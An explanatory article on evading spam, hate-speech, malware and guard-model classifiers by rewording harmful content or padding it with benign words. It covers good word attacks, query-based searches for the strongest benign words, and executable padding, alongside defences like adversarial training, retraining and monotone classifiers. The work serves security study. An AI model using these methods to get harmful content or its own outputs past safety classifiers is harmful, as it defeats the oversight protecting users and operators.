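# Evading Classifiers by Rephrasing and by Adding Benign Content

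## What a classifier does and how an attacker can change its input

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, antivirus companies use them to recognise malware, and social networks use them to find hate speech. AI companies place them around chatbots, often using a guard model, a language model that labels another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. In each of these settings, an attacker wants a harmful input to pass as harmless and usually controls what that input looks like. They can reword the harmful content, or leave it unchanged and add enough harmless material to change the classifier's decision. Both methods are easiest to see in an email filter, because its arithmetic can be simple enough to follow by hand.

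### Scores, thresholds and errors

SpamAssassin, an open-source email filter, has a long list of rules, each worth some number of points. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program checks which rules an email matches, adds up their points to get the email's score, and labels the email spam if the score reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 5.0, which the project describes as aggressive and suited to a single user. It advises internet providers to choose something like 8.0 or 10.0.

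One of the project's examples is a spam email that arrived at a server with a threshold of 9.0. Exclamation marks in the subject line added 0.65 points, a body written only in HTML added 0.32, and three other HTML rules added 0.1 each. SpamAssassin also has a component that learns from past mail which words are typical of spam, but it produced no firm estimate for this email and added almost nothing. The total was 1.3, so the email went through.

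A miss is a harmful input that the classifier fails to flag. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses, and recall is the share it flags. A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, built a detector for AI assistants that read and act on their users' mail, and tested one version of it at two thresholds. At the looser threshold, it flagged every attack in a test set from the chipmaker Nvidia, but also 27% of a set of harmless texts. At the stricter one, it flagged under 2% of the harmless texts but only 12% of the attacks. The harmless texts were deliberately filled with words that look suspicious out of context, so the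 false positive rate on ordinary mail would probably be lower.

Email filters usually favor letting messages through, since losing a job offer harms the recipient more than receiving an unwanted advertisement. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) call false positives much more harmful than misses in spam filtering, and judge filters only by how they perform at false positive rates of up to 10%. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reported that his word-based filter missed fewer than 5 per 1,000 spam emails and produced no false positives. This priority helps an attacker, because a defender who must avoid false positives has to set the threshold high, and a harmful email can then look suspicious and still get through if it scores slightly below the threshold.

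### Combining the scores of parts

Many classifiers score the parts of an input, such as its words or sentences, and then combine the scores into one number, a step called pooling. SpamAssassin adds the scores. A classifier can also take their mean or maximum.

The choice matters a great deal when most of an input is harmless. Take an email of ten sentences in which nine score 0.1 and one, a request for the reader's password, scores 0.9. The sum is 1.8, the mean is 0.18 and the maximum is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter that uses the maximum flags the email and a filter that uses the mean lets it pass. (A sum grows with the number of parts, so its threshold needs a scale of its own.)

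Machine-learning researchers call this problem multiple instance learning. The label belongs to a whole bag of parts, and the usual assumption is that one positive part makes the bag positive. Taking the maximum of the parts' scores implements that assumption directly, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out, while taking the mean weights relevant and irrelevant parts equally. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) calls the mean "definitely a bad" way to combine the scores. But the maximum depends on a single part, which can make training unstable and means that one wrongly scored sentence is enough for a false positive.

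Attention pooling is a compromise in which the classifier learns how much weight to give each part. The weights always add up to one, so every added sentence takes at least a little weight from the others. Pooling is harder to see in a large neural network that processes the whole email at once, but such a network also has to turn many words into one decision. An activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, has to do the same when it scores each word separately and needs a single overall score.

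### Evasion, poisoning and adversarial training

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US standards institute NIST publishes, separates those on classifiers by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker corrupts the data from which the classifier learns. In evasion, the attacker leaves the trained classifier unchanged and alters a harmful input so that it passes as harmless. Researchers demonstrated evasion against spam filters as early as 2004.

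In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison SpamBayes, a spam filter that organisations retrain regularly on the mail they receive. The attacker sends emails that contain an entire English dictionary. The organisation correctly labels these emails as spam, so at the next retraining the filter learns that ordinary English words are signs of spam and starts to flag legitimate mail. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 such emails were enough to make the filter useless to most people.

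Spammers can also add words typical of legitimate email to get a particular message past a filter, a technique called a good word attack. The added words lower the message's spam score without changing the scores the filter assigns to individual words. If the filter later trains on that message as spam, it will treat those words as more suspicious.

Defenders can also use adversarial training, in which they generate attacked examples, label them correctly, and train the classifier on them, usually over several rounds. NIST counts this among the most promising defences against evasion, along with methods that produce a certificate, a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the verdict. Adversarial training tends to make the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

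### What the attacker knows and what has to survive

Attackers who know nothing about a classifier can sometimes evade it by guessing. In a study summarised by NIST, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector was uncertain about and found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, using simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

Other attackers can submit test inputs and look at the results. A spammer, for example, might open an account with the email provider and send messages to it. Seeing the score is more useful than seeing only the verdict, because the attacker can tell whether a change moved the score in the right direction. Published attacks work in both situations, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute classifier, develop an attack against it, and try that attack on the real classifier.

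In the worst case, the attacker knows the whole model. Biggio and colleagues simulated this for filters that add up a fixed weight for each word and compare the sum with a threshold. The attacker's best strategy is to sort the words by the size of their weights and work down from the largest, adding words that count towards legitimate mail and disguising words that count towards spam. After 30 to 50 such changes per email, depending on the filter, every spam email in the test passed. Few spammers know this much about a commercial filter, but the assumption is plausible for open-source filters, and testing against such an attacker shows how badly a filter can fail.

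Attackers cannot change everything in the input, however much they know. Graham wrote that spammers "have to deliver their message, whatever it is." The part that must survive the change is the payload. In a scam email, the payload is whatever leads the reader to click or pay, and the reader must still be able to understand it. Malware must still run and do its damage, which rules out most random edits to its code.

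Research on image classifiers often requires instead that the change be too small for a person to notice. That requirement makes little sense for spam, because the sender can triple the length of an email or replace every sentence in it and still succeed if the recipient does what the sender wants. But it is harder to tell when such an attack has worked, because someone has to judge whether a reworded message still has the same meaning.

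### Rephrasing, outweighing and dilution

Rephrasing changes the payload's wording but keeps what it says or does. Overpowering leaves the payload unchanged and adds benign content until the verdict changes. It has two forms. In outweighing, the added content counts as evidence that the input is harmless. In dilution, the added content is neutral and works by shrinking the payload's share of the input.

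An email tells an employee that their mailbox password expires today and that they must enter it on a linked page to keep their account. A phishing filter has learned that phishing emails often combine passwords, deadlines and threats of account closure.

An attacker might rephrase this email as a relaxed note from the IT department inviting the reader to try a new sign-in page. The new version contains the same malicious link but not the words that made the original suspicious.

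An attacker can outweigh the original text by leaving it unchanged and pasting office correspondence underneath, such as meeting minutes, thanks for a report and a question about lunch. The filter has learned to associate such phrases with legitimate mail, so they lower the message's score.

In dilution, the attacker again keeps the original text but appends something long, such as a railway timetable, that the filter has not learned to associate with either threatening or harmless emails. The threatening sentences then make up a small fraction of the email, so a filter that averages over the whole email will give it a lower score.

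Whether each method works depends on the pooling, which is how the classifier combines the scores of the parts. Dilution lowers a mean but doesn't change a sum. Outweighing also lowers a sum if some parts can score below zero. Neither can lower a maximum if the filter scores each part separately. Rephrasing can work against all three because it changes the payload's score. Many real classifiers, however, score a sentence in light of its neighbours, so added text can change the payload's score too.

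A test by Hashmi and colleagues shows the difference between the two forms of overpowering fairly clearly. Padding attack emails with random benign emails did not reduce their detector's recall, and padding them with the benign emails it rated least risky had only a modest effect. Repeating the words with the most strongly negative weights, such as "please", did reduce recall. Adding bulk alone did not work against this detector. The attacker had to add evidence of harmlessness, and needed to know the model to pick the best words.

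Rephrasing has worked against a real filter, and overpowering has appeared in real mail. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), the accuracy of Gmail's spam filter fell from 96.8% to 88.0% after language models rewrote the phishing emails, and the filter missed 117 of them instead of 11. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025), Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues examined 386 phishing emails that users had reported to a French organisation in 2024. About 15% contained harmless text hidden from the recipient, including news articles and passages from Wikipedia. The researchers found no significant link between hidden text and an email's SpamAssassin score, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect, and other filters may respond differently.

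Three other kinds of attack are easy to confuse with rephrasing and overpowering. Misspellings and character tricks, such as an invisible tag in the middle of a word, stop software from recognising the words in a message that still reads much as before. Instructions addressed to the classifier can work because a language model may follow the text it is supposed to label, as Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* with models that sort news articles by topic. Poisoning changes what the classifier learns, whereas rephrasing and overpowering leave the trained classifier unchanged.

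People who defend email systems do not always make these distinctions. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, for example, uses the same term, "hidden text salting", for invisible paragraphs and for stray characters inside keywords, and recommends removing both before the email reaches a classifier.

Some attacks don't fit neatly into one category. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a phishing campaign from August 2025 whose emails carried an image file posing as a PDF. The file began with code for a business chart, made fully transparent so that it never appeared on screen. The chart is added benign content, though Microsoft thinks it was meant to mislead a person glancing at the code. The attackers had also encoded the malicious instructions as a long string of words such as "revenue", "risk" and "shares", which a script in the file translated back into working code. This resembles rephrasing,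 because the payload did the same thing in different words. It also resembles a character trick, because the string meant nothing without the script. It could also be outweighing, because a classifier that counts words might have scored the string as ordinary business vocabulary. Microsoft's filter still blocked the campaign, partly because the emails listed the same address as sender and recipient and the file led to a domain already linked to phishing.

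## Adding benign words until they outweigh the evidence

A classifier that adds up its evidence, as naive Bayes spam filters do, is the easiest to evade this way. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek called naive Bayes the most popular spam filter and estimated how many harmless words a spammer must add to get a typical blocked message through. Their estimates for the two kinds of filter they tested ranged from 9 words to more than 2,000, depending mostly on how the spammer chose the words.

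### A score made of likelihood ratios

A naive Bayes filter learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. It counts how often each word appears in each group, which gives two probabilities for every word. To judge a new email, the filter assumes that the words within each group occur independently of one another. This is the "naive" part, since an email that contains "credit" is obviously more likely to contain "card". But the assumption lets the filter multiply the words' probabilities together, so the odds that an email is spam are:

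odds = (P(spam) ÷ P(legitimate)) × (P(word 1 in spam) ÷ P(word 1 in legitimate mail)) × (P(word 2 in spam) ÷ P(word 2 in legitimate mail)) × …

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the filter can use this score instead:

score = log(P(spam) ÷ P(legitimate)) + log(P(word 1 in spam) ÷ P(word 1 in legitimate mail)) + log(P(word 2 in spam) ÷ P(word 2 in legitimate mail)) + …

The first term depends only on the fraction of incoming mail that is spam. Each of the other terms is a log likelihood ratio, which is the weight of one word. The weight is positive if the word is more common in spam, negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and zero if equally common in both.

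Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the opening term is zero, and the filter flags any message that scores 0 or more. A spam message contains four words with a weight of +3 each. With natural logarithms, a weight of +3 means a word is about 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The message scores 12, which means the odds that it is spam are about 160,000 to 1.

The spammer now adds words with a weight of −1, each about 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Twelve of them bring the score down to 0, and the thirteenth brings it to −1, so the message passes. The four spam words still count for +3 each, but the filter now estimates the chance of spam at about 27%.

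A person reading the message would still see an advertisement followed by some irrelevant words. The filter goes wrong because its independence assumption makes it count every good word as new evidence about the whole message, even though the spammer may have copied all thirteen from one paragraph of office mail, where they naturally occur together.

A thousand words with a weight of zero would leave the score at 12, so the spammer has to find words that the filter associates with legitimate mail.

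### Guessing the good words

Paul Graham, whose word-based filter had missed very little spam, doubted that spammers could find benign words that would outweigh the evidence of spam. In December 2002 he argued that they would need words that "occur disproportionately often in the user's legitimate email", such as friends' names or terms from the user's work. These words differ between recipients, and he thought spammers had no way to work them out.

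Early tests partly supported him. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviews several of them, including two of his own attacks on the POPFile filter. (He uses "poisoning" for both good word attacks and attacks on training data.) When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

In his other attack, he sent 10,000 spam messages to a single user, each with random words and a remote image that let him see whether the message had arrived. He then trained a second filter on the results and found a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile. He considered this attack impractical, and it doesn't work if the user's email program doesn't load remote images.

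Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) found that the success of adding words to spam depended heavily on the filter. They took a very short advertisement for spyware removal, added between 10 and 400 words, and made 1,000 versions at each length. The filter CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse. With 100 random dictionary words added, it labeled 978 of the 1,000 messages unsure but passed none as legitimate. With 100 common English words instead, it passed 943, and with 200 common words it passed them all.

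Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement made only a modest difference, since 735 of the 1,000 messages with 100 common words added still passed. Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected to the test emails because they had very little header information, which most filters of this type use extensively. SpamBayes might have done better on complete emails.

Lowd and Meek ran a much larger study. They trained their filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 that Hotmail volunteers had labeled, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month. Each filter used nearly 290,000 features, including words and details from the message headers.

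One filter was naive Bayes, and the other was maximum entropy, better known today as logistic regression. Both add up one weight per feature and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight separately from how often the word appears in the two kinds of mail, whereas maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together so that the filter labels the training messages as accurately as possible.

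The researchers set both thresholds for a 10% false positive rate. That is very high for a real email service, though they attributed some of it to users mislabelling messages. They also briefly tried 5% and found the filters easier to evade, as expected, because a higher threshold leaves blocked spam closer to passing.

So that the filters could be compared, their weights were rescaled to put the median blocked spam message exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. A word with a weight of −0.01 contributes 1% of that total.

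An attacker who can't test anything on the filter and adds common English words would need an estimated 845 to 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the word frequencies. The estimate is based on the typical weight of the words on the attacker's list. Adding that many words would make most emails absurdly long.

A better method was to look for words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. Attackers can easily collect spam, and public collections of news articles or online discussions can stand in for legitimate mail. With the best collection for each filter, the attacker needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Graham was right that the best words are personal, but a filter that serves millions of users also has to learn words that many of them share.

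Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because on average the words had positive weights in both filters. Lowd and Meek explain that most email was already spam by then, and that many spammers were already padding their messages with random words. An obscure word was therefore more likely to come from a spammer than from a legitimate sender. Wittel and Wu, however, had found that dictionary words worked against SpamBayes. They suspected that their result disagreed with Graham-Cumming's because of differences in training mail or scoring.

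### Learning the good words from the filter

Lowd and Meek also designed two attacks for spammers who can send test messages to the filter and see whether it flags them.

Both attacks start with one message that passes the filter and one that it flags. The attacker changes the passing message one word at a time, making it more like the spam message, until the filter flags it. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the threshold. The attacker can then add a dictionary word to the version that is barely flagged. If it now passes, the added word has a negative weight.

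The simpler attack stops when it has found enough good words. The more thorough attack also looks for the strongest ones by testing them against spam words. If a good word still gets the message through after the attacker adds a particular spam word, the good word must outweigh the spam word. Repeating this with different spam words gradually separates the strong good words from the weak ones.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: test messages |
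|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the filter | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Any good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The attacker can also test many words at the same time, so a large number of tests need not take long.

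These attacks produce word lists that a spammer can reuse in many messages, but a spammer may instead want to get one particular message through with as few changes as possible. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, from the same year, proved that this is feasible against any classifier that adds up fixed weights for features that are either present or absent. The attacker starts from a message that passes and makes it more like the intended spam by removing unnecessary differences between the two and replacing two differences with one wherever one is enough. When neither step is possible, the message differs from the intended spam by less than twice the minimum number of changes needed.

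The number of test messages an attacker must send grows only moderately with the number of features. The attacker doesn't need a large vocabulary either. In tests on the Hotmail filters, the 1,000 most common English words worked almost as well as a 23,000-word dictionary.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to defeat

At the same false positive rate, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Yet attackers who could test it needed to add only about a third as many benign words to evade it.

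The average good word had almost the same weight in both filters, at −0.024 in naive Bayes and −0.023 in maximum entropy, but the strongest sign of legitimate mail had a weight of −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in maximum entropy. In maximum entropy, the more accurate filter, a single feature could therefore provide almost two thirds of the score reduction that the median spam message needed to get through.

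Maximum entropy can give a feature a very large weight if this helps it label the training messages correctly. That is an advantage on ordinary mail, because some words are excellent evidence that a message is legitimate as long as spammers don't use them on purpose. Lowd and Meek measured accuracy on mail whose senders were not responding to their filters, so the maximum entropy filter gained accuracy by relying on words that an attacker could simply copy.

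The attacker has to find those words first, which explains why maximum entropy did better against attackers who could only guess. Comparing a word's frequency in ordinary English with its frequency in spam is almost the same calculation that naive Bayes uses to set its weights. This comparison is less useful for predicting maximum entropy's weights, because each word's weight also depends on all the other words. The collection of news articles that worked best against naive Bayes was the worst of the four against maximum entropy, where the attacker would have needed 735 words instead of 112.

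### Smaller weights, noisy answers and retraining

An obvious defence is to keep the maximum entropy filter's weights small. Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, after which attackers needed 60% to 100% more words. Attackers also needed more test messages, but at most three times as many. The filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have helped further, but it would have made the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

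A filter could also give some wrong answers deliberately, to keep attackers from learning from its responses. If the errors are random, an attacker can repeat each test and go with the majority. If the errors are more frequent near the threshold, where attackers run their tests, an attacker can infer from inconsistent answers that a message is close to it. Either way, the filter would also misjudge some real mail.

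A filter could also look for lists of unrelated words. Lowd and Meek expected attackers to get around this by searching the web for paragraphs that contain many good words, or by having a language model write sentences using those words. The second method was rather speculative in 2005, but language models can now do it easily.

Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. They split their 10,000 test messages in half and added good words to the spam in one half, choosing at random from a list of 1,000. They stopped when a message passed the filter or they had added 100 words to it. They then added this half to the training data, with extra copies to give it more influence, and tested the retrained filters on the other half.

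Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% when the attacker used any good words, and by 87% when the attacker used the strongest ones. For maximum entropy, the reduction was more than 99% in both cases. After retraining, both filters blocked almost exactly as much attacked spam as they had blocked before the attacks, and in most cases slightly more. They also did slightly better on spam without added words.

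This is an impressive recovery, but the experiment favoured the defender. The researchers chose the number of extra copies based on performance on the test data, which tends to make results look a little better than they would be on new mail. More importantly, the attacker kept using the same list of 1,000 words after the filter had learned it. A real spammer would notice that messages were being blocked and look for new words.

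Retraining therefore helps only if the defender is faster than the attacker, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is so. The defender needs correctly labelled examples of the new attack, so some users usually have to receive the spam and report it. The attacker needs a few thousand test messages to find another set of good words, and can send many of them at once. A large email provider that gets thousands of user reports an hour might well be faster, but a small organisation that updates its filter once a month probably would not be.

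Retraining on attacked spam can also have the same effect as poisoning, because the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. In one test, the share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%, and in another from 94% to 84%. The researchers suggested ignoring common words. This would protect legitimate mail and take away the spammer's easiest good words, but the filter would lose whatever evidence those words provide.

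Researchers still study these attacks, mostly on older kinds of filter. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes a study of text messages in which even one added word significantly reduced the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter. Text messages are short, so they often contain less evidence of spam to outweigh. The paper also describes filters that split each email into segments before classifying it, which proved more robust than filters that treat the email as a single bag of words.

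### The same attack on hate speech detectors

Hate speech detectors have the same weakness, even neural networks that don't add up one fixed weight per word. For *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven detectors from earlier research and added 10 to 50 random words to the end of each hateful text in the test data. In one version of the attack, they chose from the most common words in English books, leaving out words like "the". In the other, they chose common words from the harmless texts in the detector's training data, which assumes the attacker knows or can guess what those texts are like.

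The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class, before and after adversarial training on texts with added words. The F1 score combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are hateful. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that finds no hate speech scores 0.

| Detector and training data | No attack | Common words | Common words, after adversarial training | Harmless-class words | Harmless-class words, after adversarial training |
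|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Simple neural network on characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network, Twitter (hate vs. all else) | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Same network, Twitter (racism and sexism) | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Same network, Twitter (refugees and Muslims) | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
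| Recurrent network, Twitter (racism and sexism) | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on words, Twitter (three classes) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Six of the seven detectors got noticeably worse, and two became almost useless. Compared with adding common words, an attacker's knowledge of the training data made little difference to the character-based detectors, but it nearly halved the recurrent network's score.

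The detector that barely changed sorted texts into three classes: hate speech, language that is offensive but not hateful, and everything else. Most of its training data was in the offensive class, so "offensive" was the most likely alternative to "hateful". Words like "house" or "people" are not evidence that a text is offensive, so adding them didn't push hateful texts into that class. Added words outweigh the evidence only if they point towards a verdict that the attacker wants.

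These numbers probably reflect some dilution as well as outweighing. The Twitter texts averaged only about 20 words, so the attack often more than doubled their length. Gröndahl and colleagues did not test neutral filler for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the added words' meaning and how much from their number.

Adversarial training worked well for most detectors. The recurrent network recovered from 0.15 to 0.69, almost its original score. The training helped less for the network in the third row, whose training data contained very little hate speech, and it made the three-class detector worse. The researchers attributed both results to imbalanced data. Like the retrained spam filters, the detectors were tested on the same kind of padding they had trained on.

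Gröndahl and colleagues thought the problem affected ordinary classifiers in general, not just particular detectors. A hateful sentence makes a text hateful, however much harmless text surrounds it, but an ordinary classifier labels a text by which class it resembles more overall. They recommended methods that look for hateful material and ignore everything else, such as keyword searches. That would stop good word attacks, though a keyword search also flags people who quote an insult or complain about one.

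The paper is better known for the attack in its title, which removes all the spaces from a hateful text and adds only the word "love". A detector that processes whole words then receives one long unknown word followed by "love". The scores of all five word-based detectors fell to 0.00 or 0.01.

Removing the spaces caused nearly all of this drop. Without any added word, it reduced the same five detectors' scores to between 0.00 and 0.01. The two character-based detectors scored 0.54 and 0.56 with only the spaces removed, and 0.52 and 0.55 with "love" also added. The attack is effective, but it provides very little evidence of how much one friendly word can outweigh.

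The researchers also tried it on Perspective, a free Google service that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Nine insulting sentences dropped from scores of 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37. Perspective labelled anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic. The paper gives no Perspective scores for texts with added words but normal spacing.

### Toxicity detectors since 2018

Google has since replaced the model behind Perspective. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a version that reads text as individual bytes instead of looking up whole words in a fixed vocabulary. They wanted it to handle many languages and resist misspellings and other disguises. This is similar to the character-based approach that Gröndahl and colleagues recommended, and it should help against missing spaces, but it does not specifically address harmless words added to a toxic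 text.

Individual words still strongly affect the newer Perspective's scores. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that the classifier correctly flagged nine toxic sentences from an earlier study, but also gave a toxicity score of 0.8 to one of them when a negation was added before the insult.

Detectors built on large language models are considerably better at finding toxicity in text that nobody has altered to evade detection. On such text in *Optimus* (2025), the best of them reached an average F1 score of 90.3%, compared with 70% for Perspective and 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service.

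Mixing toxic and benign text can still defeat current systems. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) scattered toxic words among the words of very positive reviews. Perspective missed between 6% and 38% of the toxic sentences on their own, depending on the category, and about 70% of the mixed texts. When the researchers also highlighted the toxic words so that human readers would notice them, it missed 99%. Systems based on large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, also missed nearly all the highlighted texts. But the attack splits up the toxic sentence as well as adding benign words, so these figures don't show what effect the benign words would have if the sentence were left intact.

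It will soon be impossible to repeat any of the Perspective experiments. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, will shut it down after December 31, 2026, partly because there is less demand for a separate tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Old scores were already hard to compare with new ones. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way.

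Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. If a test adds enough benign text before the toxic part, the toxic part isn't scored at all. The result then looks as if the benign words had outweighed the toxic ones. Scoring the whole text would fix this.

### How much the attacker needs to know

The same problem affects one of the few tests of good words on language models. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained two small language models, GPT-2 and BERT, to recognise spam. They then used a much simpler classifier to find good words and tried those words on the language models, as an attacker without access to the real filter might do.

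For a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, they found eleven good words. When they put these words at the start of each spam message, both models missed all the spam. When they put them after the first sentence, the models missed between 27% and 38%. Putting them at the end had little effect, with the models missing at most 5.4%, compared with at most 3.5% without an attack. Turning the words into a grammatical sentence worked about as well as listing them.

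The position of the added words could matter because the models processed only the first 32 tokens of each message, where a token is a word or part of a word. Eleven unusual names could take up most of those tokens and leave very little spam for the models to process. Words at the end of a longer message would have had no effect because they fell outside the limit. Tang and Li think position matters because how the models process later text depends on what came before. The results for words after the first sentence are harder to explain by the limit alone, though it probably affected those too.

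The good words include "kaminski" and "enrononline", which appeared in Enron's legitimate mail and never in the spam. Graham had predicted that the best good words would be like these. Tang and Li could find them because they had a large sample of the company's mail, which an outside spammer normally would not have.

In the 2026 study of email assistants by Hashmi and colleagues, repeating the words with the most negative weights helped the attacker, even when the padding was no longer than the attack. These words included "please", "creative", "design", "minutes" and "public". Padding with random benign emails did not help.

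None of these words has much to do with whether an email contains an attack. The detector presumably learned them because they happened to be more common in the harmless emails it was trained on. An attacker would be unlikely to guess them, but anyone who can see the weights can read them off. Random emails also contain some of these words, but mixed with many others that have little effect or push the detector towards flagging the email.

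The detector also checks whether an email asks the assistant to do something its user didn't request. Padding doesn't remove that request, which may be another reason random emails had no effect. The paper doesn't report how far recall fell under the strongest attack, so we can't tell whether these checks limited the drop.

Knowledge of the model clearly made the difference in this study. But the study does not show that secret weights keep a detector safe, because Hashmi and colleagues did not test an attacker who can send messages and see which ones get flagged. The Hotmail experiments suggest that such an attacker could learn a good deal about a detector that mostly adds up word weights. In those experiments, a few thousand yes-or-no answers reduced the number of words needed against the maximum entropy model from 149 to 20, without revealing any weight directly.

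Cutting off those answers is worthwhile, and Graham-Cumming considered it essential. It is difficult for a public email service, where a spammer can open an account and look in the spam folder. It may be easier for a company's internal email assistant, if outsiders can't see how the assistant handles their messages. Secrecy makes good words harder to find, but an attacker with no feedback still needed only 112 words against naive Bayes. Adding good words doesn't work against a monotone classifier, because its score can never fall when someone adds content.

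## Scores that added content cannot lower

Adding content to an input can never lower a monotone classifier's score, so an attacker can't get a flagged input through by padding it. Security researchers have developed the idea mainly for malware, because attackers can add a lot of harmless material to a program without changing what it does.

### Why added content should not help

The argument for monotone classifiers starts from the claim that one harmful part makes the whole input harmful. Adding benign content does not remove that part, so the input is just as harmful, and a classifier that lowers its score has made a mistake.

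Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) make a similar argument in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, based on what attackers want and which changes they can easily make. Malware authors want their programs to pass as harmless, and few people want harmless programs to look like malware. Many changes are much easier in one direction. Anyone can strip Microsoft's digital signature from a program, but a malware author would struggle to get one. A program can open extra files and ignore their contents, but ransomware has to read and write most of the files on a disk to do its job. If a classifier counts only evidence of harm, attackers can't easily lower a program's score, because they would have to remove that evidence rather than add to it.

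A harmful part doesn't always make the whole harmful, especially in ordinary language. A newspaper column may quote a racial slur to condemn the politician who used it. The quoted sentence would be hate speech on its own, but the surrounding text keeps the column from being hate speech. A monotone classifier must score the column at least as high as the quotation alone, so if it flags the quotation, it also flags the column.

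The principle still holds if we treat the quotation and the words that introduce it as one part, because the column then has no harmful part. But this requires the classifier to judge each part in its context, and attackers can write context too. Someone who wants to spread the slur can put a sentence of mild disapproval in front of it.

Exploit code in a security lesson is a harder case, because the teacher has a legitimate reason to include it but a reader can still copy and use it. Whether the context should change the verdict depends on the classifier's purpose. A classifier that a university uses to find staff who attack its network should let the lesson pass. There is much less reason to let it pass when the goal is to keep working exploits away from people who might misuse them, since anyone can claim an educational purpose.

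The argument fits programs better than prose. A computer will carry out malicious instructions no matter how many harmless ones accompany them, whereas in prose the surrounding text can show that a harmful passage is only being quoted.

Even for programs, however, the argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. It concers harmful parts, but a detector usually has to work with features that are only suspicious. Ransomware reads most of the files on a disk, for example, but so does backup software. A detector could reasonably treat a program's other features as evidence that it is backup software, but a monotone detector can't if an attacker could add the same features to ransomware. Ignoring this evidence will usually make it less accurate on programs that nobody has disguised.

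### Padding programs, documents and web pages

An attacker can pad a Windows program in several ways without changing how it runs. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (Demetrio, Biggio and Roli, 2022) explains that Windows uses the headers of a program file to find each section of the program. An attacker can append bytes after the last section, insert a new section that the program never uses, or import library functions that it never calls.

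In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber used this kind of padding against Cylance, an antivirus product built on a neural network, by appending a particular set of strings to malicious files. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), about 85% of the malicious files tested got through, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Within three days Cylance released a fix that included removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining features would almost certainly still give attackers enough freedom to evade detection.

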